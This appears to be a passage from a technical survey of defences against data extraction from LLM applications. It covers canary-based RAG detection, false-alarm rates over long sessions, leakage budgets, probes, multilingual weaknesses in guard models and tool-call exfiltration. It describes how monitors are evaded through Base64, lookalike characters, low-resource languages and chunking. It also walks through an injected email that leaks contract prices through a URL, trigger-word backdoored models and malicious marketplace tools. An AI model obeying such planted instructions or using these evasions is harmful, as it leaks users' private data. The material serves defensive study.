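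Another experiment measured how much of a knowledge base an attacker could copy. Two automated attacks had up to 1,500 attempts each on three applications, which held 500 passages each. Without a defence, the attacks recovered between 50% and 97% of the passages. With CanaryRAG, they recovered between 0.2% and 8.8%, even though the experiment let them continue after every alarm. CanaryRAG flagged 0.08% to 0.15% of ordinary queries. It needed 1.9 times as much computation as an unprotected application, but added almost no delay because the two paths run at the same time.

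These results apply to copying, because the researchers counted a passage as recovered only if the output was close to the original in both wording and meaning. They argue that paraphrases lose too much detail to rebuild a knowledge base. That argument is reasonable for a technical manual, but not for a short refund rule. An IKEA-style attack asks only ordinary questions, so it contains no instruction that would disturb either path.

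Some harmless requests could also interfere with detection. A customer who asks for the exact wording of a warranty might trigger the target path, and a request to answer in French could spoil the oracle's copy. Xie and colleagues assume that text people may legitimately quote is usually public and needs no protection, but many companies have documents that only their customers may quote.

The position of a canary matters too. The open-source detectors Vigil and Rebuff put a canary word in front of the system prompt. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) found that their default checks detected none of the prompt leaks in its tests, because the models repeated the instructions without the word. The paper suggests that the models didn't treat the canary as part of the instructions. Placing canaries between sentences inside the protected text makes them harder for a model to leave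 out by accident.

### False alarms in long sessions

CanaryRAG's false-positive rate of about 0.1% per request sounds negligible, but a detector has another chance to be wrong at every turn. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) gives the formula for a system that flags a session after a single alarm. If each of *K* turns has a false-positive rate of α and the errors are independent, the share of legitimate sessions flagged is

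1 − (1 − α)ᴷ

If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns (α = 0.001) and its errors are independent, it will flag about 39% of harmless 500-turn sessions at least once (1 − 0.999ᴷ, with *K* = 500). To flag only 1% of these sessions, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.002% per turn, which is 50 times lower.

Xie and colleagues suggest blocking a user only after several alarms within a set number of requests. The table compares the two rules for a check with a 0.1% false-positive rate, again assuming that errors are independent.

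| Turns in a legitimate session | At least one false alarm | At least three false alarms |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.0% | Almost never |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.002% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.015% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 1.4% |

Waiting for three alarms gives the attacker more time. If the check flags 20% of an attacker's requests, the third alarm comes after 15 requests on average. An attacker who needs only one successful message will never trigger three alarms.

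Real errors are rarely independent. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, studied an AI agent as another agent pressed it for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret. A detector checked the agent's internal activity before each response, with a threshold that flagged 5% of responses in harmless conversations. Conversations in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 checks, so if errors were independent, the detector would have flagged about 69% of them. It flagged 59%, because its false alarms clustered in some conversations. Clustering lowers the share of sessions with at least one false alarm but makes repeated alarms in one session more likely, so the three-alarm column above is probably too optimistic.

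### What a cumulative score changes

Counting alarms wastes evidence because a request just below the threshold counts the same as an obviously innocent one. A cumulative score can use the evidence from both. Suppose 40% of an attacker's messages ask for exact wording, compared with 10% of an ordinary customer's. The software starts each session with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 0.4/0.1 = 4 after each message that asks for exact wording and by 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 after any other message.

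One request for exact wording raises a session's score from 1 to 4, and four in a row raise it to 256. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, an ordinary session has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long it lasts. A typical attack reaches 100 after roughly 15 to 20 messages. A detector that flagged every request for exact wording would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary messages.

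*E-valuator* (2025) applies this kind of test to the steps of an AI agent, limiting the false-alarm rate over the whole run rather than at each step. The guarantee depends on having the right probabilities. For example, a lawyer checking a contract may ask for exact wording in every message and would soon exceed the threshold.

Limiting false alarms over a whole session usually means missing more attacks. When Raghav set the threshold to flag about one harmless conversation in 20, the detector gave warning in only 26% of the conversations where the agent leaked the secret. With a looser threshold, it caught 82% of the leaking responses.

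*CURA* (2026), a monitor for agents that operate computers, shows the same trade-off with a cumulative score, although it detects failing runs rather than data theft. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of successful runs, it caught 28% of the failures. With a 20% limit, it caught 61%.

A badly designed score can also penalise people just for asking many questions. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a suspicion score that wrongly flagged 4.2% of simulated 50-question sessions at a threshold of 0.4, and 1.3% at 0.5. Part of the score rises with the number of questions and reaches its maximum of 0.35 after 250. At that point, an honest user needs only another 0.05 to reach the lower threshold, but the simulated sessions were too short to show this effect.

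### A budget for leaked information

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, use a running total to detect the slow theft of passwords and access keys. An attacker might obtain a key one character at a time, so that no single answer looks like a leak. After each turn, a trained model called a critic compares the answer with the real secret and 16 decoys. It estimates how likely each of the 17 is to be the secret behind the answer. If it gives the real one a probability of *p*, the estimated leakage in bits is

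log₂(17p)

If the answer reveals nothing, a good critic gives all 17 candidates the same probability, and the estimate is zero. Doubling the probability of the real secret from 1/17 to 2/17 adds one bit. Certainty about the real secret gives log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, the most one turn can add.

The monitor sums these estimates over the conversation and compares the total with a budget, which was 10 bits in the main test. Once the total reaches 90% of the budget, the monitor removes the most revealing parts of each answer. At 100%, it blocks the answer. An attacker who gains one bit per turn would get an edited answer on the ninth turn and no answers from the tenth turn on.

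The researchers tested the monitor on 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns. In four to eight turns of each conversation, an attacker tried to extract a little of the secret. The monitor detected 90% of the attacks, on average at the ninth turn. Llama Guard, which judged each turn separately, detected 12%. A check for planted fake credentials detected 6%, and a search for exact copies detected none.

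The monitor missed attacks that came early and stopped before the total reached the threshold. It also can't catch someone who obtains a whole key in one answer, because a single turn adds at most 4.09 bits. An attacker may learn more than the budget allows, because the estimate isn't an upper limit on what has leaked. Starting a new conversation resets the total unless the operator stores it for each user.

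The monitor blocked no harmless turns in this test, but every conversation contained an attack. Chauhan and Revankar measured false positives in the rest of their system on 1,000 harmless prompts, which they judged one at a time. Neither test covers a long, harmless session. Such a session would use up the budget in 200 turns if its estimates averaged 0.05 bits per turn.

CURA avoids this by subtracting a fixed allowance at every step and never letting the total fall below zero. With an allowance of 0.1 bits, the innocent session would usually stay near zero, while an attacker who gained one bit per turn would reach the budget after 12 turns. But anyone who gained less than 0.1 bits per turn could continue indefinitely.

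*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) suggests using the sensitivity labels that many companies already attach to their documents, so that repeated questions about the same confidential customer raise the score faster. As the score rises, the application could limit retrieval to less sensitive documents or require a stronger login instead of blocking the user. A false alarm would then inconvenience an honest employee without ending the session.

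### Which checks need access to the model

Chauhan and Revankar combine the budget with two other defences. One uses honeytokens, which are canaries in the form of fake credentials placed beside the real ones. If an attacker can't tell them apart and takes one at random from *m* real and *k* fake credentials, the chance of detection is

k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the share of leaked fakes that the check misses. With one real key, three fakes and a miss rate of 1%, this is about 74%. The protection disappears if anything in the text shows which key the application actually uses.

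The other defence is a probe, like the one Fomin tested. It runs after the model has processed a request but before it writes an answer, so disguising the answer should make little difference. The researchers recorded the model's normal internal activity on harmless prompts, then trained a classifier on how far new activity differed from it. They tested the probe on ten methods it had not seen in training, including Base64, lookalike characters, reversed text, paraphrase and extraction over several turns. The probe's accuracy stayed stable, while the text-based checks became less accurate under several of them.

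On a separate set of single-turn attacks, the probe ranked an attack above a harmless prompt 99.8% of the time, compared with 73% for exact matching and 90% for embedding similarity. Its false-positive rate was 1.5%. Chauhan and Revankar caution that these are laboratory results and that they knew where the credentials were in the model's input.

Only the probe requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a closed model through an API can't run it. The honeytokens, the leakage budget, AdvGuard and CanaryRAG work with text alone, although CanaryRAG must also be able to change the model's input and interrupt its answer. In single-turn tests, the combined system detected 94% of attacks with the probe and 71% without it, with false-positive rates of 1.8% and 0.8% respectively.

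Part of the probe's advantage may come from its training. Chauhan and Revankar compared it with text checks that had not learned from the same labelled examples. When Raghav trained a simple text classifier and a probe on the same data, the classifier ranked a leaking response above a harmless one 96% of the time, and the probe did so 98% of the time. An operator without access to the model's internals might get much of the benefit by training a classifier on its own sessions. But Raghav tested only leaks that repeated the secret exactly, so the probe's advantage could be larger when the attacker disguises the output.

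## Do detectors still work when the attack is not in English?

Someone could ask the support assistant for its internal refund rules in Swahili. If the assistant can handle Swahili but the intent judge in front of it can't, the language hides the attack. Language can also reveal an attacker. If a French accountancy firm's account starts sending physics, law and cookery questions in Korean, Thai and Hindi, an operator can notice that this doesn't fit the firm's business just by identifying the languages, without understanding the messages.

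### A model that reads more than its guard

Developers often use "guard" to mean a model that screens another model's inputs, answers or actions. Large general models learn many languages from their training text. A guard is usually smaller, and its developers train it mostly on labelled English examples. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) lists six earlier guards for harmful content. Two cover only English, and the other four cover 8 to 29 languages.

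A guard that can't read Swahili can't tell a demand for the refund rules from a question about a broken kettle. It may let both through and miss the attack, or block both and raise a false alarm. Researchers have found both problems in guards with language gaps.

Encodings create the same mismatch, because a large model can often decode a Base64 message that looks like random letters and digits to a small classifier. Look-alike characters do too. The Cyrillic "а" looks identical to the Latin "a" on a screen, but software stores it as a different character and may split a word containing it into different tokens. *Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) reports that its detector missed only one of 24,145 attacks, and that the missed attack used look-alike characters.

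Message length can also cause a mismatch between what the detector reads and what the protected model reads. Sentra-Guard's preprocessing cuts each prompt to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. A request that follows a longer introduction might never reach its classifier, although the protected model would read the whole prompt.

Some attackers mix several languages in one message. Bansal and Mishra tested guards on a collection of such prompts and reported F1 scores, given here out of 100. DuoGuard, which covers 29 languages, scored 53, compared with an average of 73 on six English collections. Llama Guard 3 scored 77, down from 86. Bansal and Mishra's own guard, CREST, scored 92 on the mixed prompts and 86 in English, so the mixed prompts weren't simply harder. Evidently, a guard can cover each language separately and still do worse on prompts that combine them.

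An operator can convert look-alike characters to standard ones and decode Base64 before the guard runs, but this only helps with encodings the operator has anticipated. A probe like the one Chauhan and Revankar tested is less vulnerable to this problem because it relies on the protected model's own interpretation of the text.

### Changing only the language of the request

Translating an attack usually changes its wording and clarity as well as its language, which makes test results hard to interpret. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, found a way to separate these effects. They studied guards that decide whether an AI agent's next tool call is safe, using 1,220 recorded steps, each labeled safe or unsafe, from tasks that began with one of 58 user requests.

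The researchers translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The last two are low-resource languages, meaning relatively little text in them is available for training models. The tool call, the agent's earlier steps and the correct label stayed the same, so any change in a guard's verdict came from either the translated request or random variation.

Two controls narrowed this down further. In the first, the researchers changed only the spaces in the English request to measure how often a guard changes its verdict for no good reason, then subtracted this rate from the other results. In the second, they reworded the request in English in six ways, including a terse version, a polite one, one with typos and one rewritten by a person.

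The study covered 19 guards, including four that other researchers built and released specifically for judging agents. The table gives results for those four, with changes in percentage points and ranges covering the five languages.

| Guard | Verdicts changed by English rewording | Verdicts changed by translation | False-positive rate in English, and change after translation | Detection rate in English, and change after translation |
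|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TS-Guard | 1.4 | 3.4 | 7.1% (−2.2 to +3.6) | 89.2% (−3.1 to +0.3) |
| Safiron | 1.3 | 2.9 | 18.3% (−0.6 to +0.5) | 41.2% (−3.4 to −0.6) |
| AgentDoG | 1.8 | 4.3 | 67.2% (−0.9 to +1.5) | 100% (no change) |
| ShieldAgent | 3.5 | 7.7 | 43.8% (−7.6 to −3.8) | 91.8% (−1.4 to +2.3) |

Translation changed more than twice as many verdicts as rewording did for each of the four guards. The effect was also larger in rarer languages, rising from 2.5 points in French to 4.3 in Turkish and more than 6 in Swahili and Amharic, averaged over the four guards. But a changed verdict can be an improvement. ShieldAgent wrongly flagged more safe steps in English than in any other language.

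Across all 19 guards, the kind of error that increased tended to depend on the guard's size. Every statistically significant drop in detection was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest drop was 7.4 points, in Amharic, for a guard that caught only 54% of unsafe steps in English. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters showed no drop in detection, but some blocked up to 5 points more safe steps. The error rates of leading commercial models changed by at most about one point.

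Performance on some requests is much worse than these averages. When a user asked for a highly rated hotel in Paris, TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's steps if the request was in English and 92% if it was in Turkish, which would have made the agent useless to a Turkish speaker.

Part of the effect may come from the design of the test. In about 60% of the steps, the agent restated the request in English in its notes, so the guard saw both a Turkish and an English version. TS-Guard's verdicts changed more often in those steps (4.1 points, against 2.4 elsewhere). An agent that received a real request in Turkish might write its notes in Turkish too. The 1,220 steps also come from a small number of requests, so the results are less certain than the step count suggests.

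The attacks in the study were mostly in web pages, files and other tool results, not in the user's request. The study therefore shows that people who don't write in English may get worse protection. It is weaker evidence about attackers who choose a language to evade detection.

### Why studies disagree about the gap

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) found that English scores are misleading about how well guards perform in African languages. The researchers started with questions from 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. GPT-5 wrote rules for how an assistant should handle each question, and two other models wrote conversations in which the assistant kept or broke those rules. The researchers translated the material into ten African languages with Google Translate. Eight guards and seven general models then judged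 whether the assistant had broken the rules.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for some of them.

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
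| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general model) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

PolyGuard, which did poorly in English, was the only model whose score did not fall. Translating the rules as well as the conversation lowered the scores of 11 of the 15 models. A company whose customers write in Yoruba may therefore do better to keep its judge's rules in English.

Some of the drop may come from bad translation. The researchers removed translations with low quality scores, but native speakers checked only 20 samples in each of four languages. The filtering also left between 39 examples (Nyanja) and 435 (Swahili) per language, so the English and African-language scores are not based on the same set of examples.

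Studies that test models rather than guards have found much smaller gaps. MultiJail, a collection of harmful requests in ten languages, originally showed that models were considerably less safe in low-resource languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 13 models from 2025 and 2026. The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of requests in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

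Models varied widely around that average. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were slightly safer in low-resource languages. Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points less safe, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model of the kind developers often turn into guards, was 17.4 points less safe. Lee and colleagues state that every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed within one point, but they report a 2.8-point gap for Gemini 3 Pro.

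Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that some models instead failed most often in English. They ran each MultiJail prompt ten times on 61 model configurations, and 22 of these failed most often in English: all 16 configurations of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude. The Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. The count of 22 exaggerates how common this pattern is, because a model tested at four randomness settings counts as four configurations.

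These results are compatible because a guard and a model do different jobs. A guard labels text, so researchers can count both missed attacks and false alarms. For a model, they usually count unsafe replies. A safe reply may mean that the model recognised the danger or that it misunderstood the question. Zhang and colleagues found misunderstanding in only 2.2% of cases for Grok, so it doesn't explain Grok's result, though it could still matter for weaker models.

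Translation can also weaken an attack. Lee and colleagues had professionals translate elaborate English jailbreaks into Korean, and the models' answers scored about 10 points lower for harm on a 100-point scale. When the researchers used only the harmful request, without the jailbreak wording, closed models scored slightly lower in Korean than in English and open models scored higher. The jailbreaks may have worked less well in Korean because they were designed in English.

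A developer can therefore train a leading model to refuse harmful requests in Swahili while the small guard in front of it still handles Swahili poorly. A model that refuses to explain weapons may also still repeat a customer's address, because an address isn't harmful content in the usual sense. For this reason, most multilingual tests, including those above, provide little evidence about extraction.

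### Tests of extraction in other languages

*Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) is one of the few direct tests of detectors across languages. The researchers built a knowledge base of 100 invented English documents, each containing one personal detail. The attacker knew something that identified a document, such as a ticket number, and asked for the detail in three ways and five languages. An output filter checked for email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit identifiers. The researchers then added an intent judge with English instructions.

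The output filter stopped every leak of those three kinds in all five languages, because an email address or a phone number looks much the same in a Swahili sentence as in an English one. The other 40 documents contained names and postal addresses, which the filter wasn't designed to recognise. The table gives the results for those 40, except in the third column, which covers requests about all 100 documents.

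| Language of the request | Details leaked with the output filter alone | Requests the judge blocked | Details leaked with both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 87.5% | 100% | 0% |
| German | 77.5% | 96.0% | 0% |
| Arabic | 75.0% | 96.3% | 7.5% |
| Chinese | 62.5% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Swahili | 42.5% | 76.7% | 17.5% |

Without the judge, English was the most dangerous language. The application found the right document less often when the request was in another language, and it repeated the personal detail less often too. With the judge, the only remaining leaks were in Arabic and Swahili. An attack has to get past the judge and then get an answer from the application:

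share leaked = share the application would leak × share of those that the judge lets through

In Swahili, the application alone leaked details from 17 of the 40 documents, and the judge let through a successful request for 7 of those 17. Attacks on the combined system therefore succeeded for 7 of the 40 documents, or 17.5%. In English, the application alone leaked details from twice as many documents as in Swahili, but the judge blocked every successful request. Swahili would have ranked as the safest of the five languages in a test of the model alone and as the most dangerous in a test of the judge alone.

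The exact figures are not very reliable. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, did the translating, judging and answering. It reduced about half of the direct requests in Chinese, German and Swahili to fragments of fewer than 30 characters, which may have removed the words that made them look suspicious. A Swahili-speaking attacker would write a clearer request, which might be easier for both the application and the judge to understand. The researchers also counted only exact copies, so they would have missed a name written in Arabic or Chinese script.

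Giving the judge more information helped more than changing its language. In a separate trial, Li and colleagues took 17 cases a judge had missed and showed it the document each request was aimed at. It then blocked 15 of them. But the trial didn't include legitimate questions, and a judge given a document that contains an address might block many of those too.

Models can also leak memorised training data when prompted in a language other than the one they learned it in. Xompero and Zanzotto (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, took English prompts that made models reveal email addresses, phone numbers and social media handles, and translated them into Italian, Spanish, French and German. The translated prompts still worked, and they recovered more of the English leaks from more multilingual models. A guard for English prompts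 would therefore protect the most capable multilingual models least, although an output filter for phone numbers should still work.

### Three ways to cover more languages

Operators can translate each message before checking it, train a guard on a few languages so that it generalises to many, or use a judge that already handles the language. The table compares published examples.

| Method | Languages | Result | Delay | Exposure to translation errors |
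|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate first (Sentra-Guard) | Over 100 claimed, 5 tested | Caught 94.3% to 99.5% of attacks and flagged up to 2.1% of harmless prompts | 42 to 56 milliseconds | High: every check depends on the translation |
| Train and transfer (CREST) | 100 claimed, 13 used in training, 11 unseen low-resource languages tested | Average F1 of 83 to 86 in the unseen languages, 86 in English | Over ten times faster than large guards | None in use, but most training and test texts are machine translations |
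| Multilingual judge (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5) | 5 tested with Gemini, 3 with Claude | No significant change in either error rate | Longer: each check runs a large model | None if it reads the original |

Sentra-Guard translates every message into English, so an operator can keep using English detectors. It then combines three checks: a comparison with known attacks, a trained classifier and a general model that decides whether the text is harmful. A person reviews borderline cases. Hasan and colleagues tested it only in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, which are among the easiest languages to translate. They also assume the translator can be trusted, but an attacker could look for wording that it translates into something harmless.

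Translation is much less reliable in low-resource languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) scored models on translating text through a series of languages. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 91.0 on high-resource languages to 75.4 on low-resource ones, where the next-best model scored 43.7. A guard that translates once would accumulate fewer errors. But when Li and colleagues translated requests back into English before judging them, the share the judge blocked fell from 76.7% to 71.3% in Swahili and from 96.3% to 90.0% in Arabic.

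CREST checks live messages without translating them. It builds on XLM-R, an open model trained on text in 100 languages that represents similar languages in similar ways. Bansal and Mishra used these representations to sort the languages into eight groups. They chose one or two well-resourced languages from each group, 13 in all, and trained the guard on examples translated into those languages. Training on Hindi should then also help the guard with related languages such as Sindhi.

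In tests, detectors trained on one language worked well on others in the same language group. A detector trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, slightly better than one trained on Sindhi itself, and in Assamese it came within a point of one trained on Assamese. Transfer between groups was weaker. On languages in the Indian group, training on Hindi gave an average score of 86.3, compared with 82.7 for training on Chinese.

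CREST's scores are less impressive on harder material. The larger version scored 93 on MultiJail, which contains only attacks and so can't be used to measure false alarms. It scored 70 on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, and only 57 on a collection of culturally specific material that wasn't machine-translated. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes a simpler method that compares a message's multilingual embedding with those of known attacks. It needs neither translation nor training in every language, but it depends on the known attacks including a similar one.

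Gemini 3.8 Flash, a large multilingual judge, looks like the strongest option in the study by Demirkiran and Ernstberger, but its stable verdicts across languages don't prove that it can judge a request in Amharic. It gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the user's request, because the record of the agent's steps contained all the evidence it needed. An intent judge in front of the support assistant often has only the user's message to judge.

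Older multilingual judges could raise many more false alarms outside English. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested them on emails translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English and an average of 24.1% in the other languages. For GPT-4o, the rate rose only from 10.0% to 13.7%. A newer model may do better, but an operator should measure both false alarms and missed attacks in each language its customers use, with messages written by native speakers.

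For a company with customers in France and Germany, CREST's speed may matter more than a few points of accuracy. If many customers write in Swahili or Amharic, it is safer to start with a large judge with an English policy and output filters for data that looks the same in every language. A product described as "multilingual" may not have been tested in the languages a company needs. *MIPIAD* (2026), for example, uses the word in its title but tested its detector only in English and Bangla.

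### Language as a sign of an attack

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026) describes the best-documented case in which language was part of the evidence. In a campaign to extract the reasoning of Google's Gemini models, attackers tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google identified more than 100,000 of their prompts.

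One instruction told Gemini that the language of its thinking "must be strictly consistent with the main language of the user input". Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the attackers were probably trying to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English, across a wide variety of tasks. Reasoning in the target language would be convenient training material for that. The instruction on its own could be innocent, because someone who reads Thai might want to follow the model's reasoning in Thai.

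Google said that its systems recognised the attack in real time and "lowered the risk of this particular attack", protecting the internal reasoning. It didn't say which languages the prompts used, how many accounts sent them, over what period, who was responsible, or what the systems detected or did. Elsewhere in the report, Google mentions defences that can make its models' output less useful for training a rival, and says that it disables attackers' accounts, but it doesn't connect either measure to this case. The case therefore shows that language can help explain a campaign's purpose, but not that an unusual mix of languages triggered the detection.

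An operator could still use such a mix of languages as a warning sign. Suppose 40% of the accounts in a distillation campaign use five or more languages in a day, compared with 2% of legitimate accounts, such as those of translation agencies and international help desks. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a campaign, only about one in 50 flagged accounts would belong to an attacker. That is too few to justify blocking all of them, but the flag could help the operator decide which accounts to check for a shared instruction or a suspiciously wide range of topics.

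A language mismatch can also help reveal instructions planted in a web page. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 pages with such instructions, most of them from live websites. In 24.4% of cases, the planted text shared no language with the page around it. The planted text in these cases was usually English, the language that guards read best.

A rule that looks for a second language would miss the other three-quarters of these attacks and flag many legitimate pages that contain English menus or quotations. The true share of mismatches may also be different, because the researchers found the live pages with a language-model classifier and a list of text patterns, which may have missed attacks in languages they couldn't process.

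## What does inspecting tool calls reveal that reading the conversation does not?

An attacker can plant an instruction in an email that makes the assistant send private text to a stranger in the arguments of a tool call. The instruction never appears in the user's message, and the private text need not appear in the assistant's reply. Most users never look at tool call arguments, so the whole conversation can look normal.

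### One email and three checks

Suppose an employee of the support company asks an assistant to summarise an email from a courier firm. Someone has hidden instructions in the email, and the assistant follows them:

1. It reads the courier's email.
2. It searches the inbox for the prices in a supplier's contract.
3. It requests a web page from the attacker's server, with the prices encoded at the end of the page's address.
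4. It writes an accurate summary of the courier's email.

The page can be blank. A web server receives the full address of every page someone requests, so the attacker gets the prices in the address as soon as the assistant requests the page.

| Check | What it receives | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intent judge | A request to summarise an email | Harmless |
| Output check | An accurate summary that contains no contract prices | No leak |
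| Tool-call check | A request to an unfamiliar server, with a long string of letters and digits in the address | Suspicious |

The tool-call check can also examine the inbox search, but this is weaker evidence because an assistant may look up an old message to understand a new one. The check must hold the web request until it finishes, since a leak found in the log afterwards can't be undone.

### Five ways to check a call

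Some companies, including OpenAI, already scan the arguments of tool calls. The simplest check is whether the destination is on an allowed list. If the assistant may contact only the company's own systems and a few named services, the request to the attacker's server fails no matter how the attacker has encoded the prices. The list is of little use if the assistant has to browse the open web. The operator also has to restrict email recipients, because an email tool always contacts the same mail server but can write to anyone. Data can still leave through a permitted service that outsiders can read, such as a public code repository.

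Other checks measure the length and randomness of an argument. Encoded data tends to be long and to use many different characters about equally often. Software can measure this as entropy, in bits per character:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the argument's characters that are c, and the sum runs over each distinct character. Ordinary English scores a little over 4, while a long random string of Base64's 64 characters scores close to 6. But a 16-character string can't score above log₂ 16 = 4, so an attacker can stay under the threshold by sending the data in short pieces.

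Length limits have the same weakness. Base64 uses four characters for every three of plain text, so a cap of 100 characters per call still lets through 75 characters of text, and a 1,000-character record takes 14 calls. With the usual limit of 5 to 20 tool calls per user request, an attacker could extract the whole record in one to three requests. Both checks would also flag ordinary download links, which often contain long random identifiers, but miss a web search that contained the contract prices in plain words.

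The application can instead compare each argument with the private text that its tools have already returned in the session. This would catch the plain-word search, and the encoded prices if the software can decode them. It would miss a paraphrase, or a fact as short as the name of an illness. It would also have missed the July 2026 leak from Claude through an alphabetical set of links, because the planted page had supplied every URL and no single request contained private text. The order of the requests carried the information, and each choice among 26 links can convey up to log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. The comparison would also flag some legitimate calls, such as booking a delivery, which requires the customer's address.

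Data-flow tracking depends less on what the data looks like. The software labels each item with the people who may read it, and anything made from two items gets only the readers they have in common:

readers(result) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

If the employee and the courier may read the email, and the employee and the supplier may read the contract, then only the employee may read a text based on both. The software would block that text from being sent to the attacker, whether or not the model had encoded it. But a model processes everything in its input together, so strictly, anything it writes after reading the contract could depend on the contract. The software would therefore also block a harmless reply to the courier. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) mentions two research systems that control data flow this way. CaMeL derives permissions from the user's request, which the attacker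 can't edit, and RTBAS screens for the earlier data that a call depends on.

Another model can also judge whether a call serves the user's request. This is easy in the example, since summarising an email does not require a page from an unknown server. It would be harder if the employee had asked the assistant to compare courier prices online, because a search that included the company's own prices might look helpful. The judge's verdict can change with the language of the user's request, and it may be less reliable for unfamiliar tools. The judge also reads text that an attacker may have written, so it can be manipulated in the same way as an intent judge.

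### A model trained to steal

In the example, a detector could at least find the planted email. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026) studies an attack that needs no planted text. As in *RAGLeak*, the attacker tampers with the model so that certain words trigger the theft. The attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as a specialist assistant and waits for people to install it.

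Zhang and Pei trained three models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, to leak user data when a request contained certain everyday words from a field such as livestreaming or dementia care. The model read the user's stored details and sent them, encoded, in the address of what looked like a documentation search. This happened in more than 94% of requests that contained the trigger words. With triggers of two or more words, it happened in at most 0.3% of unrelated requests. The models' scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%, so a company testing one before installing it would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

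The researchers then tested protections that many RAG applications already use: seven rerankers, which sort retrieved passages by relevance, and two guardrail products, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. All nine checked the passages that the attacker's server sent back but not the outgoing request, which had already delivered the user's details.

| What the attacker's server sent back | Passed the rerankers | Also passed NeMo Guardrails | Also passed LLM Guard |
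|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevant information only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| The same, plus an open request for personal details | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| The same aim, reworded as factual statements | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

These figures show how often the attacker's reply got through to the model, not the share of thefts that the guardrails missed. A reply with only relevant information contained nothing to detect. The other two kinds of reply were meant to make the assistant draw out more personal details in later turns, and the guardrails stopped many of the open requests. Zhang and Pei estimated how much an attacker could gain this way but did not measure it. They estimated that over five turns an attacker would get about 7.8 of ten personal details if the user always cooperates, and less than one if the user has only a 25% chance of cooperating at each turn.

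They propose four remedies and test none of them:

- Search and web tools could contact only approved servers, with quotas on the volume and randomness of what they send.
- Software could audit arguments for long unreadable strings and for values taken from stored memory.
- The application could separate tools that read private memory from tools that write to the network, so that no task uses both without explicit permission.
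- Operators could verify where a model came from and scan its tool use for hidden triggers, as well as its text.

Separating the tools looks the most robust of these options because it doesn't depend on recognising the data, so it would have stopped this attack under any encoding. But it would also interrupt an assistant that looks up a user's saved address to find a nearby shop, so somebody would have to approve many harmless combinations of tools.

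### Installed tools that ask for too much

A list of allowed destinations does not protect against an approved tool that is itself malicious. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) demonstrates an attack in which a user installs such a tool from a public marketplace. The tool's name and description make it seem necessary for many tasks and imply that it needs full information to work properly. The agent therefore passes it the user's request, the conversation history or the list of installed tools as arguments, and the tool's code can forward them to the attacker. A check on the agent's calls finds only a call to an approved tool.

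The researchers trained a language model to write such names and descriptions by testing them on an agent based on Qwen-3-8B, a small open model. That agent then chose the malicious tool in 86% to 92% of new tasks, depending on the kind of information the tool was designed to collect. When the target was the user's request, the agent copied it almost word for word. The same tools worked on agents based on GPT-5.1 in 67% to 85% of tasks. In a separate test, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases. It then passed on text that was very close in meaning to the private text.

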